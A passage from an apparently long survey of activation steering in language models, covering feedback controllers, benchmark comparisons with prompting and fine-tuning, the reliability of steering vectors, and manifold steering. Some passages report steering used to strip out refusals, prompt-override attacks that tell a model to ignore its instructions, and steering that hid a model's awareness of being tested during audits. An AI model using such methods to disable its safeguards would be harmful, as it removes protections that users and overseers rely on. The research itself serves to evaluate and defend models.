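The researchers next compute the Jacobian of each transformer block with respect to the last token's activation. They do this at the average activation for the desired examples, then run the backward recursion to get a gain matrix G(k) for each layer. All of this happens once, before the model is used. During the run, the controller measures the projection and adds

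u(k) = (λm(k) − v(k)·h(k)) G(k)v(k)

The bracketed term is the current error. With a setpoint of 7.5, the controller adds 2G(k)v(k) when the projection is 5.5 and nothing when it is already 7.5.

The vector G(k)v(k) is the same for every prompt, so Activation-LQR still steers along one fixed direction per layer, with a strength and sign that depend on the error. The Jacobians can turn that direction away from v(k), towards a change that later layers will preserve or amplify. For a single concept, the method could also store only the vectors G(k)v(k), which would take up about half a megabyte for Llama 3 8B, instead of the gain matrices, which take up about 2 gigabytes.

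### Are transformer blocks locally linear?

Computing new Jacobians for every token would be very slow, so the method relies on each layer having similar Jacobians for different inputs. Skifstad and colleagues tested this by comparing 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. They scored how far two matrices share their strongest output directions, from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, the middle layers scored around 0.5. Random matrices scored much lower, and other models showed the same pattern.

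The assumption is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where concepts are usually easiest to read and steer in experiments. The score also compares only a layer's output directions, not the inputs that produce them, and a controller needs both. Suppose one matrix turns (x,y) into (x,0) and another turns it into (y,0). Both produce outputs only along (1,0), so their similarity is 1, but the first matrix leaves a deviation of (1,0) unchanged while the second reduces it to zero.

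A layer's Jacobian might predict the effects of strong steering badly even if it hardly varied among ordinary inputs, because strong steering can activate neurons that are inactive on ordinary text. Feedback partly compensates for these errors because the controller measures the actual projection again at the next layer.

### What the guarantee covers

Skifstad and colleagues prove a limit on how far the activations can stray from a reference path. With one number per layer, the argument comes down to

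|next deviation| ≤ |a − G| × |deviation| + ε + (L/2) × deviation²

Here ε is the amount by which the reference path fails to follow the model, and L measures how curved the layer is. Suppose the last two terms together never add more than 0.1 per layer. If |a − G| is 0.5, each new error halves at every later layer, and the errors can never total more than 0.2. If |a − G| is 1.2, the errors grow, and after 30 layers the limit on their total is more than 100, which is too large to be useful.

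In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviation stayed within the limit at every layer. But the researchers estimated L from sampled runs, so an unusual prompt could exceed that estimate. The limit was looser for adversarial prompts and prompts in another language, although the controller still tracked its target well.

The theorem and the test also apply to a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the reference path. The controller used for steering corrects only the part along v(k), so deviations in other directions can persist and later affect the projection.

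More basically, the guarantee covers a projection, not behaviour. If the toxic examples contain many insults but few threats, the controller could hold the projection exactly at its setpoint while the model writes a threat. The analysis also covers only one forward pass at a time, so it does not bound what happens as the model generates a long text. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, extend the method to video generators and recommend combining it with prompt filtering or output moderation. In their tests, the method cut the share of videos with prohibited content from 36.9% to 14.6% in one model.

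### Gains and costs

Skifstad and colleagues compared Activation-LQR with other methods on RealToxicityPrompts. One of these, Setpoint-PID, is a PID controller that they built themselves. It measures the error against the same kind of setpoint during the run, but does not use Jacobians. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Method | Measures the error during the run? | Toxic outputs | Perplexity | MMLU |
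|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 4.16% | 8.95 | 54.5% |
| Activation Addition | No | 1.10% | 11.42 | 35.8% |
| Mean-AcT | No | 0.50% | 8.70 | 54.6% |
| PID Steering | No | 0.86% | 8.20 | 54.0% |
| Setpoint-PID | Yes | 0.80% | 11.68 | 53.2% |
| Activation-LQR | Yes | 0.18% | 12.26 | 53.6% |

Activation-LQR produced the fewest toxic outputs but had the highest perplexity. Mean-AcT, which adds fixed vectors, produced about three more toxic outputs per thousand but did not raise perplexity. Someone who cares about fluency might prefer Mean-AcT.

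Feedback had a clearer advantage in the larger models. In Qwen-2.5-14B, Activation-LQR cut toxic outputs from 3.26% to 0.12%, while perplexity rose only from 8.30 to 9.01 and MMLU fell by less than a point. Activation Addition did almost as well on toxicity, at 0.16%, but MMLU fell from 79% to 61%. Mean-AcT and PID Steering did not reduce toxicity in this model. In Llama 3.1 70B, Activation-LQR cut toxic outputs from 5.64% to 1.12%, compared with 2.32% for Setpoint-PID.

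The researchers also steered models towards truthfulness and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by refusing to answer. Activation-LQR raised Qwen-2.5-14B's score from 53 to 76 but lowered its MMLU score from 79% to 72%. ODESteer, which responds to the current activation without predicting later layers, reached 72 and lost less than one point on MMLU. On Llama 3 8B, Activation-LQR and Setpoint-PID scored almost the same, at 63.6 and 63.0, up from 46.2.

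Activation-LQR can also control how strongly a concept appears. When the researchers steered stories that began "Once upon a time" towards football and church at the same time, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the share of stories with football content from 14% to 90% and the share with church content from 2% to 62%.

Measuring and correcting the activation at every layer slows generation. On one graphics card, Llama 3 8B generated about 47 tokens per second without steering, 48 with Activation Addition, and 34 with either feedback controller. The user also has to tune the weights Q and R as well as λ.

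### How much of the gain comes from feedback?

Activation-LQR differs from a fixed vector in its feedback, setpoints and use of Jacobians, so its success does not show which of these matters most. Comparing it with Setpoint-PID helps to separate their effects, since both controllers use feedback and the same setpoints.

Skifstad and colleagues tested Setpoint-PID and Activation-LQR on especially toxic prompts at several values of λ. At λ = 1, Setpoint-PID cut Gemma-2-2B's toxic outputs from 33.2% to 4.5%, while Activation-LQR cut them only to 12.4%. At λ = 2, Setpoint-PID made the text incoherent, but Activation-LQR did not. The researchers suggest that looking ahead is mainly useful when the target is extreme.

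However, the two methods can steer by different amounts at the same λ. LQR stops short of its target because it also penalises large interventions, which is why it left a deviation of 1 in the one-step example. A fairer comparison uses settings that produce similar text, measured, for example, by the share of distinct word pairs in the output. This share falls when a model repeats itself.

| Model | Controller | λ | Toxic outputs | Distinct word pairs |
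|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Setpoint-PID | 1.5 | 0.4% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Activation-LQR | 2.5 | 1.0% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | Setpoint-PID | 1 | 2.7% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | Activation-LQR | 2.5 | 1.3% | 55% |

By this comparison, the simpler controller was slightly better in Gemma-2-2B and slightly worse in Llama 3 8B. The Jacobians may therefore add less than the main results suggest, although distinct word pairs are only a rough measure of quality.

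*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) tests feedback more cleanly by keeping the steering vector and its strength fixed and varying only which tokens receive it. Its controller, CLABS, measures how far the current projection is below a setpoint and keeps a running average of recent errors. The larger the current shortfall and the average error, the more likely CLABS is to steer the current token. The paper compares CLABS with other rules that steer the same share of tokens.

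In Gemma 2 2B, steering every token away from toxicity raised perplexity on ordinary instructions from 23.0 to 41.2. Steering a random 80% of tokens gave 39.9, but steering the 80% selected by CLABS gave 26.5. A simpler rule based only on the current token's projection gave 27.8, so most of the benefit came from measuring the activation and little from using past errors. Across two models and three target behaviours, CLABS and the simpler rule also changed behaviour more than the other rules did at the same budget, so the gain in fluency did not come at the expense of control. On the emotion targets, CLABS achieved 89–92% of the full effect by steering about half of the tokens.

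Eshraghi and colleagues also prove that CLABS is stable, assuming that steering a token shifts the next token's projection by a constant amount on average. Their running average gives older errors progressively less weight, so it reduces the permanent error but doesn't remove it. Even if the assumption is true, then, the proof does not guarantee that the projection will reach the setpoint.

*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) made a similar comparison in a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over several passes. A constant push at the controller's average strength had much less effect than feedback and corrupted 20.8% of outputs, compared with 7.8% with feedback. Together with the CLABS results, this is good evidence that adjusting the push to the current activation can help even when the total amount of steering is the same.

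### Feedback in robots

Robots are a useful further test because their success is easier to measure than the quality of a text. Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, 2026) steered models that predict both future camera images and a robot's movements. These models often fail when the camera moves, the gripper starts in an unusual place, or the images contain noise. The researchers found directions that separate normal conditions from disturbed ones, and compared adding a fixed vector with a version of LQR.

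Full Jacobians would be far too large for these models, so the controller works in a subspace of a few dozen dimensions built from the differences between normal and disturbed activations. In simulated household tasks, one of the models, Cosmos-Policy, had these success rates:

| Disturbance | No steering | Fixed vector | LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Gripper moved | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
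| Noisy images | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |

Each figure comes from 150 trials and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so none of the differences between LQR and the fixed vector is conclusive by itself. The researchers suggest that the fixed vector did well on noisy images because noise is especially easy to separate in the activations.

In another model, LingBot-VA, normal and disturbed activations were hard to separate, and neither method improved success much. Feedback can't make up for a poor direction, but it did less harm here than the fixed vector. On noisy images, the fixed vector reduced success from 59% to 38%, while LQR reduced it to 56%.

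These controllers measure an internal projection. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) measured the robot's behaviour instead. Their PID controller compared the height of a simulated arm with a target, such as twice its starting height, and adjusted the activations of ten neurons accordingly. Task success stayed near the unsteered rate of about 71%, whereas strong fixed steering reduced it to as little as 1.8%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of feedback because the fixed steering was so strong.

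Because height is measured directly, a small error means the arm is at the right height, whatever the neurons represent. The robot may still fail its task, so Babu and colleagues also trained a controller by reinforcement learning, with rewards for both steering and task success. Its success rate was 74% when steering height and 76% when steering speed.

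## How reliable is steering, and how does it compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

A well-written prompt usually changes a language model's behaviour better than steering does when side effects are taken into account. The best of the trained steering methods come close to prompting and sometimes do better, for instance when users try to talk the model out of the developer's instructions. Steering with a plain difference of means is much weaker, and its effect varies widely between behaviours and prompts. The toxicity and truthfulness results for feedback controllers don't show whether steering is better than prompting, because they compare steering methods with one another and with an unsteered model, but not with a written instruction, which a developer could often use instead.

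### What a fair test needs

Many tests of steering use multiple-choice questions, which only check whether the model gives one letter a higher probability than another. A vector that works on these questions can still ruin an essay the model writes, so a fair test includes free-form answers. It also compares steering with an equally carefully designed prompt that asks for the same behaviour.

Testing many steering strengths and reporting the best score overstates how well steering works. Suppose that 14 strengths all work equally well, and that each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-scoring strength will seem about 0.17 better than it is, on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the strength on some prompts and reporting results on others. They should also put similar effort into tuning every method they compare.

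A steering vector for the sea could score perfectly on the target behaviour by making the model repeat "sea", so researchers also need to measure fluency, relevance to the question, general ability, and behaviours they did not mean to change. Stronger steering usually increases both the effect and the damage. If one method achieves an effect of 1.0 with damage of 0.3, and another achieves 0.8 with damage of 0.1, researchers can't tell which is better until they reduce the first method's strength so that its damage is also 0.1 and compare the effects.

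### AxBench

In January 2025 Wu and colleagues released AxBench, which met several of these conditions and became a common benchmark for later methods. It tests two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each layer has 500 concepts, taken from machine-written labels for sparse autoencoder features. Each concept comes with 72 responses that contain it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary responses from the model under test.

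To test steering, the researchers had the model answer ten everyday instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. Another language model judged each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the question scores zero. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and the other five to calculate the reported score. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request.

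A separate test measured how well each method detects text that contains the concept. The score is the probability that the method gives a random positive example a higher reading than a random negative one. Some negative examples use a word from the concept in a different sense, to catch methods that react only to the word.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
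| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B only | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (trained low-rank additions to weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
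| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained on the output | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The methods rank very differently on detection and steering. The linear probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. Choosing the sparse autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, instead of relying on the features' labels, raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

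The detection scores are higher than they would be in practice. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone is enough for most of the test. The test also uses equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while most concepts are rare in real text. When the researchers added enough negatives to make only about 1% of examples positive, all the methods did worse. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the difference-of-means method's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, fell from 0.92 to 0.71.

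Prompting steered better than ReFT-r1 in both models, but its lead was much larger in the bigger one. Prompting's average score rose from 0.71 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 in Gemma-2-9B, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. This is probably because larger models follow instructions better, which helps prompting but not steering with a vector.

Wu and colleagues accept that misleading feature labels partly explain sparse autoencoders' low score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues in reply that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, and treats successful steering as a check on whether a feature's label is right.

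### How much of the gap have later methods closed?

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on preferences. Each training example pairs an instruction with two responses, one with the target concept and one without. Training makes the response with the concept more likely relative to the other when the vector is applied, and less likely when the model's positive component along the vector is removed. The table compares these vectors with prompting and with vectors trained only to imitate the response that contains the concept.

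| Model and layer | Prompting | Preference-trained vector | Imitation-trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.663 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.568 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.788 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.580 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 | 1.219 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 | 1.228 |

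The last column is the most surprising because the original AxBench also included a vector trained to imitate responses, and it never scored above 0.072. The new versions scored at least 0.568 on the same Gemma 2 models. The main changes were varying the steering strength during training and searching much harder for good training settings. Switching from imitation to preferences added only 0.01 to 0.10 to the score. AxBench's original ranking therefore reflects both how well each method was tuned and what it can do.

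In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompted instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern most steering methods don't reproduce. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns to imitate a prompted model by estimating from each token's activation how strongly to steer it. PSR compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on persona-steering tests. This fits the finding that the CLABS controller did less damage by choosing which tokens to steer.

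Whether steering beats prompting also depends on the benchmark. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* found prompting strongest on AxBench, but its own steering method beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested. AxBench mostly tests whether a model can be made to write about a given topic, which is easy to name in an instruction. It may be harder to write an instruction that makes a model more truthful.

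Fine-tuning's rank varies across studies. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared LoRA with a "shift adapter" on Gemma-2-2B. LoRA scored 0.914 and the shift adapter 0.867, a small but statistically significant difference. In the original AxBench, LoRA had scored only about 0.64 on this model. On Gemma-3-27B, the preference-trained vector scored 1.269, well above the 0.982 for a LoRA trained on the same preferences. Wu and colleagues note that a more thorough search for settings might have improved LoRA's score.

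### What else does steering change?

AxBench checks only whether an answer is relevant and fluent, so a method could rank first even if it made the model worse at mathematics. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, also tests knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models.

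The researchers varied the strength of each adjustable method and plotted the presence of the concept against an average of 11 side effects. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also doing more damage. Some did beat the prompt on AxBench's own score, including the version of PSR that steers at every layer. Part of the results for Gemma-2-2B, all on the judge's scale of 0 to 2 except the last column, were:

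| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tailored by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Simple fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| PSR at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Preference-trained vector | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

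PSR's answers expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored prompt's, but lost about four times as much relevance. The simple prompt did worse than the tailored one on nearly every measure, so comparing steering only with a simple prompt would make it look better than it is. The last column compares English prompts with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. Most methods still produced the concept in the other languages, but many answers became less relevant or less fluent.

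The average gives all 11 side effects equal weight, but a developer may care about some much more than others. Some steering methods beat the prompt on particular abilities. Weak steering also improved some unrelated scores, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. If any small disturbance could have caused the improvement, the reversed vector should have caused it too. A vector for one concept therefore seems to contain part of another.

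Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for such effects among behaviours that matter for safety. They steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, using five methods that need little or no training. They then measured everything else in their benchmark, which covers nine areas. Two formulas summarise the results, where a change is the steered score minus the unsteered one:

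effectiveness = average of change / (1 − unsteered score), over the target tests

entanglement = √(average of change²), over all the other tests

If steering raises a target score from 60% to 80%, it closes half of the gap to 100%, so its effectiveness is 0.5. If two other scores change by +6 and −8 points, the entanglement is the root mean square of those changes, about 7 points. Squaring the changes stops them from cancelling out.

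Removing refusals, a test of how easily someone could disable a model's safeguards, was the most effective intervention, but it also lowered performance on questions of everyday morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers anywhere from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, depending on the model. Social behaviours such as sycophancy worsened by up to 76%. These were the largest side effects across many combinations of model, method and target, so typical ones are smaller. But a developer trying to reduce hallucinations would have no obvious reason to check for a political shift.

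In SteeringControl (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, Siu and colleagues found that side effects can go unnoticed because studies of refusal had usually looked for them in tests of truthfulness or reasoning, where the changes were fairly small. Sycophancy and the tendency to claim human traits changed more. The researchers also tested conditional steering, which edits the activations only when a prompt's activations resemble a chosen pattern. This often reduced the side effects considerably with little loss of the intended effect.

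### Why does the same method work for one behaviour and fail for another?

An average improvement can hide many failures. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Contrastive Activation Addition on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. They built each vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other questions, each with one answer that matched the behaviour and one that did not. For each question, they measured

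m = score of the matching answer − score of the other answer

The scores are the values the model computes before the softmax. The effect of steering on a question is the change in m. If m rises from −2 to −1.5, the vector has raised the intended answer's score relative to the other's, although the model still scores the other answer higher.

On about a third of the questions, the vector lowered m instead of raising it. The share ranged from 3% for one behaviour to 50% for another. Many of these shifts may have been too small to change the model's answer, but a developer still can't assume that a vector that works well on average will help on a particular prompt.

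More data would not have helped much. Vectors computed from different random sets of 200 to 500 examples for the same behaviour had cosine similarities above 0.99, so they were stable estimates of the average difference, but some still steered badly. Changing the format of the training prompts did not solve the problem either. The researchers tried seven formats, varying whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Their vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but on average they worked about equally well.

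Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours will be easy to steer. One is agreement among the differences between paired examples. If d(i) is the difference for pair i and v is their average, then

agreement = average of cosine similarity between d(i) and v

If two pairs have the differences (3,1) and (3,−1), their average is v = (3,0) and the agreement is 0.95. If the differences are (1,3) and (1,−3), the average is v = (1,0) and the agreement is only 0.32, because v points in a very different direction from both differences.

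The other predictor is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues measure this with d′, which was used earlier to compare directions for reading. It is the gap between the two groups' average projections, measured in standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1, and a threshold halfway between the averages classifies only 69% of examples correctly, assuming normal distributions. Adding the vector moves the average negative example to the positive average in both cases, but in the second case many negative examples are already beyond that point.

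Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses rank correlations to test both predictors across the 36 behaviours. Behaviours with higher agreement or higher d′ tended to show larger steering effects and fewer shifts in the wrong direction, and these correlations were statistically significant. But with 36 behaviours, a rank correlation of about 0.33 is enough for significance at the 5% level, so significance alone doesn't show that either measure is accurate enough to approve a vector without further tests. The two measures are also correlated with each other, so they are not independent evidence.

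These measures are useful in practice because a researcher can compute them from the training activations before steering anything. If the differences point in many directions, a single fixed vector is unlikely to work well. The tests covered only one model and multiple-choice answers, so the same thresholds may not apply to free-form text or to methods that adjust the vector to the context.

### Does a method that works in one model work in another?

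*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on far more models than the methods' inventors had used. Two of the methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A task vector is an activation recorded from a prompt with examples, such as five countries with their capitals followed by a sixth country. Researchers then substitute it for the activation in a prompt without examples. A function vector is a sum of average outputs from selected attention heads, which researchers add to the activations instead of replacing them.

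The study tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation. It compared the results with each model's accuracy when given five worked examples. With default settings, function vectors recovered more than 90% of that accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching over layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads raised this to 52%, and task vectors reached 35%. The 52% is optimistic because it uses the best result from the whole search.

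The most effective layer also varied widely. In Mistral 7B, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 attention heads, although the method assumes that a handful of heads carry the information about the task. A comparison of the models' designs yielded no general explanation for the differences.

The third method, DoLa, changes the output probabilities by contrasting the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the first Llama 7B, which belongs to the model family on which DoLa was originally tested. It made no difference in Llama 3 8B and lowered accuracy from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B.

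None of these methods uses a contrast between behaviours, so the failure rates don't apply directly to vectors for sycophancy or refusal. But Siu and colleagues studied such vectors and also found that results depended on the combination of method, model and target. If a method works well in one model, that is a reason to try it in another, but it still needs to be tested there.

### When does each approach make sense?

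Prompting is the best starting point when a developer can describe the desired behaviour and the model follows instructions well. Its advantage over activation steering is greatest for detailed requests. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested control over personality, sentiment and language at three levels of detail. Prompting scored about the same at every level, while steering matched or beat it at the coarsest level but fell far behind at the two finer ones. For example, a vector that makes a model more cheerful is easier to find than one for a particular way of being cheerful.

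Steering compares better with prompting when users may try to override the developer's instructions. When Wu and colleagues rewrote users' requests to draw out ordinary concepts that the model was meant to avoid, prompts suppressed those concepts better than vectors did. They also tested 20 rules about what a model must not do, with users telling the model outright to ignore its instructions, and here vectors often did better. In Gemma-3-27B, the prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275 and the preference-trained vector 0.734. Larger models relying on a prompt resisted these attacks less well, probably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better.

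The vector's performance still depended on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, slightly below the prompt's 0.561. The attacks also targeted a weakness that only prompts have, and someone who knew about the vector might find another way around it. Another attack filled the context with examples of broken rules. Repeating the developer's prompt after the user's message defended against this attack about as well as the vector did, but it made the model more likely to reveal the prompt.

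Supporters of steering also point out that a user can adjust its strength continuously. As the results for PSR show, this helps when the user wants a stronger effect than a prompt achieves and can accept some loss of relevance. It also helps in experiments that compare several strengths of one behaviour. Steering can also change internal representations that are awkward to address in words. In the audits of Claude described earlier, researchers used steering to suppress its recognition of a test, whereas an instruction not to think about being tested would have revealed the test.

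Steering doesn't require retraining the model, but the steering methods that perform about as well as prompting require training a vector or a small network. A difference-of-means vector needs no training, and Yang and colleagues found that it keeps much of its effect with only a few examples, though that effect is small to begin with. Steering's low resource use matters most when a developer wants many optional behaviours from one model, because each vector takes up only a few kilobytes and is easy to switch on for a single conversation.

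Fine-tuning makes more sense when the behaviour should apply to every conversation and the developer has suitable examples. After training, LoRA's changes can be merged into the weights, so the model runs at its usual speed and needs no extra instructions, though switching between many such changes is slower. Fine-tuning is also worth trying when a prompt fails and the activation differences used to compute a steering vector point in different directions, because it can change how the model responds to different inputs, while steering pushes every activation the same way.

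## What if a concept lies on a curve rather than a line?

Adding larger and larger multiples of a steering vector moves an activation along a straight line. If a model arranges the values of a concept along a curve, that line can lead to activations that ordinary text never produces. The best-known example of such a curve is the days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle.

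### The circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping sparse autoencoder directions that pointed in similar ways. An idealised version puts Monday at (1,0) on a circle of radius 1, and each later day another 51.4 degrees (a seventh of a turn) further round:

| Day | Angle | Position |
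|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) |

No single direction can represent this arrangement. The first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. Along any other direction, the projection also rises for part of the week and falls for the rest, so it doesn't preserve the order of the days. Numbering the days from 1 to 7 along a line would preserve their order but put Sunday as far as possible from Monday.

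Linear probes can still read the day from the circle, using one probe for each of its two coordinates. The dot product with Wednesday's position is also highest for Wednesday. The circle lies in a plane, and the model can add the day's vector in that plane to its other features in the usual way. The circle therefore contradicts the strong linear hypothesis only because one feature needs two dimensions.

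A two-dimensional pattern might just be two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent features, or into two that never occur together. The circle's coordinates are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. In practice, the researchers measured how reducible each feature was, and the weekday circle was among the least reducible of the 1,000 groups they examined in GPT-2.

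They also tested whether models use the circle by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. GPT-2 has the circle too but got only 8 questions right, so having the circle is not enough to do the calculation.

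Steering in a straight line takes the activation off such a circle. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the activation is at (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 from the centre. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are both about 0.8 away, almost the distance between neighbouring days (0.87). No single steering vector means "one day later" either, since moving from Monday to Tuesday requires adding (−0.38, 0.78) and moving from Thursday to Friday requires adding (0, −0.87). Averaging the week's seven steps gives exactly zero, because together they lead back to the start.

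### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, propose moving activations along the curve instead. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and recorded activations at layer 28 of 32. They reduced each activation to 64 principal components and averaged the activations for each correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the average for Wednesday. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through these averages in their known order. This curve is their estimate of the activation manifold, the curve on which the model's natural activations for these answers lie. It is a closed loop for weekdays and months, and has two ends for letters and ages.

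The researchers fitted a second curve to the model's behaviour. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to every possible answer, with one extra category for all other tokens. They measured how far apart two sets of probabilities p and q are with the Hellinger distance:

d(p,q) = √(½ × sum of (√p(i) − √q(i))²)

A model certain of Monday is 0.54 away from one split evenly between Monday and Tuesday, and 1 away from a model certain of any other day. If the model were always certain, all the days would be equally far apart. Behaviour forms a ring only because the model gives most of its remaining probability to neighbouring days.

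If the two curves match, answers that are far apart on one should be far apart on the other. The table gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the behaviour curve.

| Task | Measured along the activation curve | Measured in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

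The method partly explains the near-perfect figures. Both curves pass through the same answers in the same order, so distances along both grow with the number of answers in between, whatever the curves' shapes. The straight-line figures are more informative. On a perfect circle, straight-line distances would still have a correlation of about 0.98 with distances along the circle, so a figure of 0.36 implies a curve with much sharper bends or folds.

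Steering gives stronger evidence because it changes the activations. For each pair of answers, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one average to the other in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve, and ran the remaining layers at each step. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, probability jumped between answers that are not neighbours, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of some of these lines, the combined probability of unrelated tokens was higher than that of any single answer.

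The researchers measured how unnatural the outputs were by adding up how far they departed from the behaviour curve over the whole route. They also ran the experiment in reverse. They took a path along the behaviour curve, used numerical optimisation to search for activations that would produce the probabilities along it, and measured how closely these activations followed the activation curve using R².

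| Task | Departure, curved route | Departure, straight route | R², path found from behaviour | R², straight route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search did not use the activation curve as a target, so the match is evidence that the curve matters to the model's outputs. But the researchers searched only within the first 32 of the 64 components they had used to fit the curve, so they could not have found solutions elsewhere in activation space. The match was also fairly loose when the concept was age.

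The straight and curved routes start and finish at the same activations, so either can be used to change the answer from Monday to Thursday. The curve matters when the goal is an intermediate result, such as a slightly more cautious model.

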